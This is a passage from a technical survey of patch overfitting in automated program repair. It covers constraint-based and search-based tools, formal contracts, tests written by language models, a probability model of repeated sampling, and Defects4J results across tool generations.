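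The effect of who wrote the tests also carried over only in part. When the KLEE tests guided the repair, the overfitting share rose to about 95% for CVC4 and Enumerative but hardly changed for SemFix. For Angelix it was either 73% or 79%, since the paper's text and table differ on five patches. Both figures are close to the 75% found with the instructor's tests.

By default, Angelix derives its constraints from two tests and adds others only when a candidate fails them. Using every guiding test from the start should make the constraints stronger. On IntroClass, this lowered Angelix's overfitting share slightly, to 70%. On Codeflaws, it raised the number of patches from 81 to 126 and the overfitting share from 54% to 81%. Le and colleagues point out that Codeflaws provides only about 3 tests per program to guide the repair, compared with 40 to judge the patches, so even an expression that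 fits all the guiding tests has met few constraints.

### Generated tests as extra constraints

If the constraints are too weak, a test generator can supply more. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* describes UnsatGuided, a method that Yu and colleagues built around Nopol, a constraint-based tool for repairing `if` conditions in Java. The extra tests come from EvoSuite, which records the faulty program's outputs as the expected ones. UnsatGuided adds the tests one at a time and keeps each one only if Nopol can still find a patch within twice its original time. It discards the rest on the assumption that they contradict the developers' tests.

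Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with a small function:

```
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 0 && x < 5)    // should be x < 8
        x++;
    else
        x--;
    return x;
}
```

The function is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the developers' tests require f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8 and f(10) = 9. Nopol may change the bound to 10, which fixes 5, 6 and 7 but breaks 8 and 9. The original program handled 8 correctly, so EvoSuite's test for 8 records the right answer and leads Nopol to the correct bound. EvoSuite's test for 5 records the wrong answer, 4. No single range satisfies that test along with f(1) = 2 and f(7) = 8, so UnsatGuided discards it.

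Now suppose the developers' tests require f(6) = 7 and f(8) = 7 but don't cover f(7). Nopol may produce a patch with a bound of 7, which leaves f(7) wrong. EvoSuite's test for f(7) records the faulty answer. The incomplete patch gives the same answer, so no contradiction appears, and the test stays and requires the wrong answer.

The results on real bugs follow the same pattern. Nopol found patches for 42 of 224 bugs in Defects4J, a benchmark of faults from open-source Java projects. Generated tests, with their expected outputs corrected against the developers' fixed versions, revealed regressions in 19 of the patches and incomplete fixes in 13; 6 patches had both. UnsatGuided reduced the regressions in 16 of the 19 and removed them in 6. Of the 13 incomplete fixes, 2 improved, 2 got worse and 9 stayed the same. Most of the judging tests came from other EvoSuite runs, but they also included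 the ones that had guided each patch, which favours UnsatGuided a little.

Reducing regressions seldom made a patch correct. Yu and colleagues also compared the patches by hand with the developers' fixes and judged 2 of the 42 original patches correct. The number rose to 3 with UnsatGuided.

The same comparison shows how many wrong patches withheld tests can miss. Of the 40 wrong patches, 14 passed every generated test, so using those tests alone would have put the overfitting share at 62% of patches instead of 95%. The generated tests did, however, expose faults in three of the five Nopol patches that an earlier manual analysis had judged correct.

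### Formal contracts as the judge

A contract states what a piece of code may assume about its inputs (the precondition) and what it must guarantee about its result (the postcondition). For the `absolute` function, which should turn -3 into 3, a suitable postcondition is:

```
result >= 0  and  (result == x or result == -x)
```

A program verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every input the precondition allows. It would reject the patch `if x == -3: return 3` because of inputs such as -7, even without a test for -7. A verifier can also find inputs that people forget. In Java, even `if x < 0: return -x` fails for -2,147,483,648, because the positive counterpart is too large for a standard 32-bit integer and negating the number returns it unchanged.

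Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods*, argue that neither tests nor manual review can establish that a patch is correct. They ran seven repair tools on faulty versions of Java programs that had full contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), then checked the patches with an automatic verifier. About 59% of the patches were correct and about 41% overfit. That overfitting share is much lower than those for GenProg or Angelix, but the programs and tools differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the stricter verification.

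A later contract study, by Zemín, Godio and colleagues in 2025, was less favourable to the tools. It ran GenProg, Angelix, Nopol and the contract-aware tool AutoFix on IntroClass programs, and found them more likely to accept a wrong patch than to produce a correct one. It checked the patches with Pex, which generates inputs for C# code and searches for one that violates the contract. According to Wu and colleagues, the study then reran each violating input on the patched code in its original language. A violation is firm evidence that a patch breaks the contract, but finding none does not prove that the patch satisfies it, because Pex may have stopped searching too soon.

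Zemín and colleagues also gave the tools much larger test suites to guide repair, with about 100 and about 1,000 tests. Overfitting fell, but the tools produced few new correct patches. Wu and colleagues report that larger suites could reduce the yield of correct patches, because under a fixed time limit, running more tests leaves less time to try candidates.

A proof shows only that a patch satisfies its contract. If the contract for `absolute` said only `result >= 0`, a verifier would accept the patch `if x < 4: return 3`, which returns 3 for every number below 4. If the contract said `result > 0`, the verifier would reject the correct patch, which returns 0 for the input 0. A partial contract therefore lets a patch overfit much as weak tests do, and a wrong contract can exclude good patches.

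Large repositories are harder still, because most of their code has no written contracts. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) had language models write a formal specification for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. The models could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests while they wrote. A version of the fixed code had to satisfy the specification, while the faulty version and most versions with a small deliberate error had to violate it. Other models then tried to write incorrect code that would still satisfy the specification.

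Ma and colleagues used the specifications to judge patches by Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test had counterexamples. This figure still depends partly on testing, because the proofs concern a translation of the new code into a language that a verifier can handle, and they assume certain properties of the existing functions it calls. Ma and colleagues checked the translation by comparing outputs on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and they tested the assumptions in a similar way. The figure also depends on the specification matching what the person who reported the issue wanted, which no proof can show.

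When the model received a correct specification, it resolved 95.1% of issues, up from 85.0%. Part of that gain probably comes from the precise statement of the requirement, which bug reports often lack. When the model wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually specified only part of the required behaviour, such as `result >= 0`.

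*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* goes further and treats overfitting as an unavoidable consequence of undecidability. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended on all inputs. But this limit does not explain everyday cases like the `absolute` example, which a verifier can settle at once if it has the right contract. In such cases, the repair tool lacks information about what the program should do.

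### Tests that language models write themselves

Language-model agents usually have to get that information from the issue, and many turn it into a test that they use to accept or improve the patch. Ahmed and colleagues measured how reliable this is on 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agentless, a system with a fixed workflow, wrote the patches, and e-Otter++ wrote the tests. Both used the same model, either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o. The researchers then checked the patches against the benchmark's hidden tests and the relevant regression tests.

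A second experiment used the tasks where the patch had failed the generated test. The model read the execution logs and chose whether to revise the code or the test, for up to 15 rounds. In a third, the model refined its code against the hidden tests. The table gives the number of patches that failed the judge, out of those that passed the tests used to accept them, with one patch per task.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
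|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 58 of 176 (33.0%) |
| After refinement against generated tests | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |
| With the hidden tests revealed | 13 of 223 (5.8%) | 22 of 194 (11.3%) |

In this experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the stronger model, produced more correct patches than GPT-4o and a smaller share of overfitting patches. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are old by 2026 standards.

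Refinement raised the overfitting share because most of the patches it added were wrong. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 failed. The model's code and test had disagreed on these tasks from the start, so the tasks were probably harder or the tests worse, and the failures don't show that refinement usually spoils good patches. Of Claude's 8 successful refinements, one started from a patch that already passed the hidden tests, and on two other tasks refinement turned a correct patch into a wrong one. The net gain was 5 tasks, so the correct yield rose along with the overfitting share.

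Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether the code had passed. Fewer patches passed, but of those that did, 13 of Claude's 18 and 12 of GPT-4o's 17 were still wrong.

The low shares in the last row of the table, 5.8% and 11.3%, count only patches that broke existing behaviour. Once the model has seen the hidden tests, they can no longer be used to judge its patches, which leaves only the regression tests. A patch that special-cased the hidden tests and broke nothing else would therefore count as correct. Still, the figures show that a patch can satisfy the developers' own tests for an issue and damage another part of the program.

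Some of the generated tests were themselves faulty, and better code would have failed them. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate these cases from those where the test was sound but the patch was too narrow, since that would have required inspecting many cases by hand. The 21.8% and 33.0% for generated tests therefore combine faults in the patch with faults in the test. One model wrote both, so both could reflect the same misreading of the issue. The models also seldom attributed a failure to the test. In the 22 cases where Claude's refinement ended in a pass, it had changed only the code in 18, only the test in 3, and both in 1.

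## Why a larger search can return more wrong patches

GenProg repaired few bugs correctly, partly because its edits could express few correct patches. SPR and Prophet can make more kinds of edit in more places, and they produced many more correct patches than GenProg. But when their developers enlarged the search further, both tools repaired fewer bugs correctly. A related problem arises when a language model samples many candidate patches for the same task.

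### SPR and Prophet

Both tools repair C programs and search the same candidate patches, which they generate by applying hand-written transformations to the 200 most suspicious statements. The transformations can tighten or loosen an `if` condition, make a statement run only under some condition, insert a conditional `return` or `break`, initialise memory, replace one variable, function or constant with another, or copy a statement and alter it.

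Many of these edits need a new condition. The tools first insert a placeholder and check whether any sequence of true and false values for it would make the tests pass. If one would, they look for a real condition that produces those values. In the baseline version, the condition checks whether a program value equals, or does not equal, a constant observed for it during a failing test. The condition `x == -3` from the `absolute` example has this form, so the search space includes patches that special-case a test input.

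The tools return the first patch that passes, so the order in which they test candidates determines which passing patch they return. SPR uses a hand-written order. It tries changes to existing conditions first, then new `if` statements and guards, then replaced statements and other insertions. Prophet fits a statistical model to a collection of correct human patches, using features such as the kind of change, the surrounding code and how the program uses the values involved. The model estimates how likely each new candidate is to be correct, and Prophet tests the most likely ones first.

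### Sixteen search spaces

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied what happens when these search spaces grow. They used 69 of the 105 bugs in GenProg's benchmark, leaving out 36 that they regard as deliberate changes. They created 16 search spaces by letting the tools edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements and by switching two extensions on or off. One extension allows conditions with `<` and `>` and comparisons between two program values. The other allows small expressions, such as the sum of two variables, as replacement values.

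For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. Of the other 24 bugs, 15 had at most one correct patch in any space, and none had more than four. Long and Rinard ran both tools on these 24 bugs for up to 12 hours per run and recorded every plausible patch.

Plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, were usually hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, but only tens of times as common for PHP. In the baseline search space, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches for bugs outside PHP, of which 7 were correct. For the PHP bugs, 18 of 285 were correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, since no other program had more than 773. PHP is a single program, so other features of its code or bugs may also have contributed.

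The ranking overcame much of this disadvantage. The baseline space contained correct patches for 19 bugs, and the first accepted patch was correct for 11 of them with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Ranking mattered most where the tests were weak, as they were for the 11 bugs outside PHP. If a developer read up to ten of Prophet's plausible patches for each of these bugs, they would find a correct patch for 5 bugs in Prophet's order and about 2 in random order. For the 13 PHP bugs, they would find a correct patch for 11 in Prophet's order and about 10 in random order.

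The table compares the baseline space with the largest one, which has 2,000 statements and both extensions. It counts bugs, out of the 24.

| | SPR, baseline | SPR, largest | Prophet, baseline | Prophet, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First accepted patch correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| First accepted patch wrong | 10 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| No patch within 12 hours | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

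The largest space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but the number of bugs Prophet fixed correctly fell from 15 to 6. Among the first accepted patches for each bug, Prophet's overfitting share rose from 32% (7 of 22) to 65% (11 of 17), and SPR's rose from 48% to 56%. These shares understate overfitting in both tools because they leave out the 45 bugs for which any plausible patch would have been wrong.

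Long and Rinard give two reasons why a tool can find fewer correct patches in a larger search space. A larger space contains more wrong patches that pass the tests, and the tool may accept one of these before it reaches a correct patch, which they then call "blocked". A larger space also takes longer to search, so the tool may run out of time before it reaches a correct patch.

Prophet's results on the 13 PHP bugs show the two effects separately. In the baseline space, its first accepted patch was correct for 10 bugs and wrong for 3. With the richer conditions added, it was correct for 7 and wrong for 6. No search timed out, so blocking caused the whole drop. With 2,000 statements and the original conditions, it was correct for 7 and wrong for 2, and the other four searches timed out. Outside PHP, the number of timeouts stayed at two, probably because a wrong patch soon passed the weaker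 tests.

Enlarging the search from 100 statements to 200 raised the number of bugs Prophet fixed correctly from 12 to 15, and the number SPR fixed correctly from 9 to 11. No further enlargement raised either number.

### A probability model

A repair system can request patches from a language model one at a time until one passes the tests, even though the model has no fixed list of candidates. TokenRepair, described in *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025), does this with a limit of 50 patches per bug. A simple probability model shows how this stopping rule affects the proportion of patches that overfit.

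Suppose each candidate for a task is correct with probability p, and a wrong candidate passes the tests with probability a, the false acceptance rate. Assume that correct candidates always pass and that the tries are independent. A try then has three possible outcomes:

- a correct patch that passes, with probability p
- a wrong patch that passes, with probability (1 − p)a
- a wrong patch that fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − a)

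The system accepts a patch in the first two cases, so

overfitting share = (1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a)

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. After a failure, the next try has the same probabilities as the last, so a patch accepted on the fortieth try is no more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first. More tries only make it more likely that the system accepts a patch.

Across a set of tasks, though, the overfitting share can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 0.05, with p = 0.9 for 50 easy tasks and p = 0.01 for 50 hard ones. The overfitting share is 0.6% on each easy task and 83% on each hard task, however many tries the system makes. The table gives the expected number of tasks with each result.

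| Maximum tries per task | Easy tasks with a patch | Hard tasks with a patch | Correct patches | Overfitting patches | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 3.0 | 45.5 | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 53.6 | 19.3 | 27% |
| 50 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 39.9 | 41% |

With one try, almost all the accepted patches are for easy tasks, but with 50 tries, nearly half are for hard tasks, where most accepted patches are wrong. More tries therefore raise both the number of correct patches and the share of accepted patches that overfit, even with the same generator and tests. Going from 1 try to 50 adds about 12 correct patches and 37 wrong ones, so the extra tries are worthwhile only if a wrong patch does less than a third as much harm as a correct one does good.

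### Three ways for a repair system to get stronger

A stronger system may have a better generator (higher p), search more (more tries), or fit its patches more closely to the tests (higher a). The next table changes one quantity at a time from the 50-try case. It also includes stronger tests, which lower a.

| Up to 50 tries per task | Correct patches | Overfitting patches | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|
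| As above | 57.7 | 39.9 | 41% |
| Better generator: p = 0.1 on hard tasks | 84.2 | 15.8 | 16% |
| Patches fitted to the tests: a = 0.2 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 49% |
| Stronger tests: a = 0.01 | 65.9 | 15.8 | 19% |

A better generator finds correct patches more often and lowers the share of patches that overfit. When a system fits its patches to the tests, as some agents do with tests they can see, that share rises and the system finds fewer correct patches, because a wrong patch more often ends the search before a correct one appears. Long and Rinard found the same effect in ranked searches, where wrong patches that passed the tests blocked correct patches ranked below them.

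Stronger tests raise the correct yield here because p is above zero on every task. If p is zero, every accepted patch is wrong whatever the value of a, and stronger tests can only reduce the number of accepted patches. GenProg's re-run with stronger tests matched this case.

A new system often has both a better model and a larger search budget. The better model tends to raise the share of returned patches that are correct, while the larger budget tends to lower it. An increase in the number of correct patches alone does not show which effect is larger.

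### Repeated sampling with imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran a close equivalent of this model on real programs. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, so the language models wrote new functions rather than repairing old ones. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. The researchers accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval tests and used the much larger HumanEval+ suite to check whether those programs were correct.

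Stroebl and colleagues found that the proportion of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries. This surprised them at first, since each try is independent of the others, but they explain it by the mix of tasks. A model nearly always solved some tasks and hardly ever solved the rest. The easy tasks dropped out after a few tries, leaving those on which a passing program was more likely to be wrong.

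They also built a version of the model with easy and hard tasks, using values from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. For Llama, p was 0.87 on the 58% of tasks that were easy and 0.13 on the rest, and a was 0.25. With these values, one try gives a correct program on 56% of tasks, and the overfitting share is 16%. With unlimited tries, the figures are 72% and 28%. The overfitting share rises less than in the invented example because the hard tasks are less hard.

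Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was better not to try at all. The proportion of wrong programs rose steeply with more tries for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

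Stroebl and colleagues also found that the overfitting share, the proportion of passing programs that are wrong, was higher for weaker models, as the formula predicts for a lower p. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, presents a replication on the same benchmark but measures the false positive rate a, which is the proportion of wrong programs that pass. This rate rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The opposite trends don't necessarily conflict, because the two papers measure different quantities.

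Both results can hold at once. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and a = 0.015, while a strong model has p = 0.9 and a = 0.31. The values of p are invented. The overfitting share is then 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. A strong model's wrong programs presumably tend to be nearly correct, failing only on unusual inputs that a small test suite seldom includes. So a can rise with the quality of the generator even if the generator never sees the tests, and estimates of a from an older model will be too low for a newer one.

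Iyengar also derives a general formula that allows correct candidates to fail. If a correct candidate passes with probability t, then after N tries

P(correct patch) = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + (1 − p)a

The first factor is the proportion of accepted patches that are correct, and more tries cannot raise it for a given task. The second is the probability of accepting any patch. Iyengar let p and the error rates vary between tasks, fitted the model to a small number of tries, and predicted the results of many more. The average error was 1.7 percentage points on HumanEval, for up to about 128 tries, and 2.1 points on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, for up to 8,192 tries. An ordinary fitted curve that did not model the tests had errors of 2.1 and 2.8 points, so the data support the model but do not clearly distinguish it from alternatives.

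Real tasks vary in difficulty across a range rather than falling into two kinds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows mathematically that when success keeps rising slowly over thousands of tries, as it often does in repeated sampling, many tasks must have success rates close to zero on a single try. If repair tasks are like this, a larger budget keeps reaching harder tasks, for which the formula gives a higher share of overfitting patches.

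### Repeated sampling on repair tasks

There is less evidence from actual repair. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix changes one file. The proportion of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. They used the same tests to select patches and to evaluate them, withholding none, so the 56% is the proportion of issues with a plausible patch.

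Under this model, overfitting patches should be most common among the issues that only the later attempts solved. If each wrong patch independently had a 1% chance of passing the tests, an issue that the language model could never repair would still have a 92% chance of counting as solved after 250 attempts. Brown and colleagues did not check the patches against other tests, so their data do not show how many were wrong.

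*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports an experiment in which four models generated up to 200 candidate patches per bug and researchers checked every plausible patch by hand. Three of the models each had only one bug whose first correct patch came after the 30th candidate. For the fourth, DeepSeek-Coder, 77% of the correct patches came within the first 30. Correct patches thus became scarce as the search went on, which is consistent with a mix of easy bugs and nearly impossible ones. The study did not break down the wrong patches by number of tries, so the main prediction, that the share of overfitting patches rises as the search continues, remains untested on program repair.

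### Where the assumptions fail

Correct candidates sometimes fail the tests. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one of these solutions failed. Often the problem allowed several right answers but the test accepted only one. They also found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. With enough tries, a patch may pass such a test by luck.

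Rejecting correct patches is especially harmful when there are few attempts per issue. Iyengar analysed patches an agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified, with a second language model estimating whether each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that the second model rated 0.5 or higher lowered the proportion of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The false acceptance rate a also varies between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In the HumanEval data of Stroebl and colleagues, the overfitting share was above 10% on 70 of 150 tasks, and a subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the difference between weak and strong models. More tries therefore add patches for weakly tested tasks as well as for hard ones.

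The result depends most on the assumption that wrong patches pass or fail the tests independently of one another. A language model may make the same mistake every time it attempts a task, and then its wrong patches all pass or all fail together. In the extreme case, 5% of tasks have tests that accept every wrong patch, and the other 95% have tests that accept none. One try still gives 45.5 correct patches and an overfitting share of 5.7%, but 50 tries give about 68.5 correct patches and a share of 3.8%. The share falls because extra tries on most tasks can produce a correct patch but not an accepted wrong one.

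A larger search raises the overfitting share only if it keeps producing different wrong patches, some of which the tests miss. The search spaces of SPR and Prophet contained many different wrong patches. Language models probably fall between repeating one wrong patch and producing a different one each time. Iyengar lists near-duplicate answers among the things the general formula does not cover, and their effect is likely largest when the number of tries is large.

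The tests may share the generator's mistake. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one false statement to the description of each programming task. A model then wrote 64 programs from that description, and the system chose among them using tests written from the same description. The hidden tests stayed the same. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the false statement increased the proportion of tasks on which the system chose a wrong program although a correct one was available. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the proportion rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

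For example, if both the program and the tests assume that a list is always sorted, no test will include an unsorted list. Including the false statement lowered the proportion of generated tests that contradicted it by 18.9 percentage points for this model. Removing the statement from only the test writer's instructions reduced the number of wrong choices. Adding more tests or programs from the same source recovered little, while checks that did not rely on the false statement recovered more. The value of a is high for exactly the mistakes that the generator tends to make, and extra tests that miss the same cases barely lower it.

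Both p and a may also vary between tries. Prophet tests its most promising candidates first, so p falls as the search goes on, and the overfitting share can rise within a single bug. An agent that reads test results and revises its patch may raise p, a or both from one try to the next. Either a higher a or harder tasks could explain why most of the patches that refinement added in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment were wrong. Separating these explanations would require comparing refinement with the same number of independent tries on the same tasks.

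## Correct and plausible patches on shared Java bugs, from genetic search to language models

According to the probability model, better generators lower the overfitting share and longer searches raise it. Repair tools have changed in both respects since GenProg, so only counts of correct and plausible patches from real tools can show which effect was larger. Most of these counts come from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs used to test repair tools of every generation.

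### Defects4J and its labels

Defects4J is a collection of reported bugs from open-source Java projects, each fixed by a commit that made at least one failing test pass. Unrelated changes were removed from each fix, so the faulty and repaired versions differ only in the repair. The version used in most of the older studies has 395 bugs from six projects, including the chart library JFreeChart, the Closure compiler and the mathematics library Commons Math. The projects are well tested compared with the programs in GenProg's benchmark, and four of them have 12,182 tests in total.

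Papers usually call a plausible patch correct if their authors judge it equivalent to the reference patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, collected patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct and worked out the rules behind the labels. One rule accepts an `if` statement in place of a conditional expression, as in this bug from the Commons Lang library:

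```
// reference patch
classes[i] = array[i] == null ? null : array[i].getClass();

// patch by TBar, a template tool
if (array[i] == null) continue;
classes[i] = array[i].getClass();
```

The reference patch stores `null` when an element is missing. TBar's patch skips the element, which has the same effect because a new Java array of this kind is already filled with `null`. Other rules allow extra null checks or an exception with a different message.

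Such judgements can be too strict or too lenient. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed textually from the reference patch, so a labeller who accepted only textual matches would have rejected a quarter of them. The labellers are often the tool's own developers, who have a reason to be lenient. Ye and colleagues found ten overfitting patches that the tools' developers had labelled correct, with mislabelled patches coming from 6 of the 14 tools they examined.

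Even careful labellers can disagree about whether a patch is correct. ARJA, DeepRepair and jGenProg all produced the same patch for one JFreeChart bug. The ARJA developers called it correct, the DeepRepair developers called it overfitting, and the jGenProg developers could not decide. After discussing it with Ye and colleagues, the DeepRepair and jGenProg developers agreed that it was correct.

### The counts across generations

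Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, ran Nopol, jGenProg (a Java version of GenProg) and jKali (a Java version of Kali) on 224 of the bugs. Each tool had three hours per bug and stopped at its first plausible patch. One researcher judged each patch and a second reviewed the verdict. They labelled the patch "unknown" if they had doubts or disagreed. Of 84 patches, they judged 11 correct, 61 incorrect and 12 unknown.

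For template tools, the table uses Liu and colleagues' results for TBar, which combines fix templates from many earlier papers. They ran TBar on all 395 bugs and also kept only the first plausible patch for each.

The last two rows come from *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) and count every distinct plausible patch. One set of patches comes from ten tools that do not use language models, which Petke, Martinez and colleagues ran for up to eight hours for *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair* (2024). The other comes from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair that typically generates up to 20 candidates per bug.

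| Approach | Tool | What is counted | Plausible | Correct | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | jGenProg | first patch for each bug | 27 | 5 to 9 | 67–81% |
| Deletion only | jKali | first patch for each bug | 22 | 1 to 4 | 82–95% |
| Constraint solving | Nopol | first patch for each bug | 35 | 5 to 10 | 71–86% |
| Templates | TBar | first patch for each bug | 72 | 24 | 67% |
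| Various older methods | ten tools | all distinct patches | 819 | 129 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned language model | RepairLLaMA | all distinct patches | 170 | 63 to 142 | 16–63% |

The ranges in the first three rows depend on whether the unknown patches were correct. RepairLLaMA has a range because Williams and colleagues count 107 of its patches as overfitting, but *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) reports that 79 of these were labelled without a review, since someone had already found a correct patch for the same bug. If all 79 patches were correct, the overfitting share would be 16% instead of 63%.

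The correct patches from the oldest tools were simple. In one Commons Math bug, the code called `solve(min, max)` when it should have called `solve(f, min, max)`, and jGenProg added the missing argument exactly as the developers had. The wrong patches mostly removed behaviour that no test checked, or fitted the test data. For example, if a failing test used a 2×2 matrix, the patch might work only for matrices of that size. Martinez and colleagues list 21 bugs whose tests are so weak that a patch can pass them just by removing code.

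At face value, the table suggests that newer tools overfit less. Even if RepairLLaMA's share of overfitting patches were 63%, it would be well below the 84% for the ten older tools. But a tool with a lower share can still return more wrong patches. TBar returned 48 wrong patches, compared with at most 22 for jGenProg, because it patched many more bugs.

### Sixteen tools under the same conditions

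The rows of the table come from experiments with different bugs, time limits and labellers. Liu and colleagues removed much of this variation for 16 older tools. They gave the tools the same 395 bugs and the same ranked list of suspicious statements, allowed up to 10,000 candidates per bug, stopped at the first plausible patch, and labelled all the patches by the same rules. Nopol and a related tool, DynaMoth, could not use the shared list on the Closure bugs, so they have no results for those bugs. The rules do not cover every way a patch can be correct, so the overfitting shares may be somewhat too high.

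Under these conditions, jGenProg patched 20 bugs, 5 of them correctly, and TBar patched 72, 24 of them correctly. (The paper gives TBar's proportion of correct patches as 30.8%, but 24 of 72 is 33.3%.) TBar produced more overfitting patches than jGenProg (48 versus 15), but they were a smaller share of its total (67% versus 75%). TBar patched 17 of the 20 bugs jGenProg patched, and 55 others.

The share of wrong patches does not fall steadily from one kind of tool to the next. Among the four template tools, it ranged from 64% for FixMiner to 84% for kPAR. Two tools that repair conditions were at opposite extremes, with 97% for Nopol (30 of 31 bugs) and 23% for ACS (5 of 22). ACS is older than TBar and stands out for how it chooses among candidates, ranking possible conditions using dependencies between variables, the program's documentation and conditions mined from existing code. It repaired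 17 bugs correctly, 7 fewer than TBar, but returned only 5 wrong patches.

The overfitting share can differ even between implementations of the same method. Two research groups wrote Java versions of Kali, called jKali and Kali-A. The overfitting share was 76% for jKali and 95% for Kali-A, which patched 40 more bugs but fixed fewer correctly.

Durieux and Martinez (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, collected the counts that earlier papers had published for many of the same tools. The next table compares those counts with those of Liu and colleagues. The figures are numbers of bugs, and patches of unknown correctness count as wrong.

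| Tool | Published: correct / plausible | Overfitting share | Liu and colleagues: correct / plausible | Overfitting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | 17 / 23 | 26% | 17 / 22 | 23% |
| SimFix | 34 / 56 | 39% | 25 / 68 | 63% |
| ARJA | 18 / 59 | 69% | 6 / 58 | 90% |
| jGenProg | 5 / 27 | 81% | 5 / 20 | 75% |
| Nopol | 5 / 35 | 86% | 1 / 31 | 97% |
| jKali | 1 / 22 | 95% | 6 / 25 | 76% |

The overfitting share for ACS hardly changes, but the shares for SimFix, ARJA and jKali move by about 20 points or more, and not all in the same direction. The published experiments used fewer bugs, different fault localisation and different labellers. Changing these conditions can therefore shift a tool's overfitting share by about 21 points, which is the smallest possible gap between the ten older tools and RepairLLaMA.

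Liu and colleagues excluded tools that learn from data because those tools need more than a program and its tests. Their experiment therefore compares genetic search with templates under controlled conditions, but it does not cover language models.

### Why RepairLLaMA's lower share is hard to interpret

Wu and colleagues report that *Automated Program Repair* (Renzullo and colleagues, 2024) documents differences among repair papers in how they define correctness, what they assume about the fault's location, when they stop searching, and whether the benchmark was in the training data. Most of these differences favour RepairLLaMA when it is compared with older tools.

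RepairLLaMA was evaluated on bugs that each lay in a single function, and it rewrote that function without having to find it first. For 483 of the 484 bugs with candidate patches in the archive, the developers' fix was entirely inside that function. An older tool that starts from a list of suspicious statements can pass the tests by changing the wrong part of the program.

Some older tools also had to be given the faulty method, and two of them had low overfitting shares. In the published counts, 6 of the 31 bugs JAID patched had no correct patch (19%), and neither did 7 of the 26 SketchFix patched (27%). ACS had to search through the suspicious statements and also had a low share, so a tool can achieve one without being given the faulty method.

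The choice of bugs also matters. Williams and colleagues kept RepairLLaMA patches only for bugs that the older tools had also attempted. However, the older tools also attempted bugs that RepairLLaMA's evaluation left out because the fix was not confined to one function. Earlier papers selected bugs even more narrowly. Elixir's developers, for example, reported 26 correct repairs among 41 patched bugs, but tested it on only 82.

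The older tools could also try more candidates, because they had up to eight hours while RepairLLaMA was limited to about 20 candidates per bug. In the probability model, trying fewer candidates lowers the overfitting share.

Stopping rules affect what a paper counts. Song and Oh (2025) report that TBar's top-ranked patch was correct for 29 bugs and that its list included a correct patch for 37, so a paper could report either number as the bugs TBar repairs. Counting every patch can also give a very different overfitting share. For PraPR, a tool that tries many small mutations, Wu and colleagues cite a set of 1,988 plausible patches, of which 83 were correct. About 96% of those patches overfit, though the share of bugs could be much lower.

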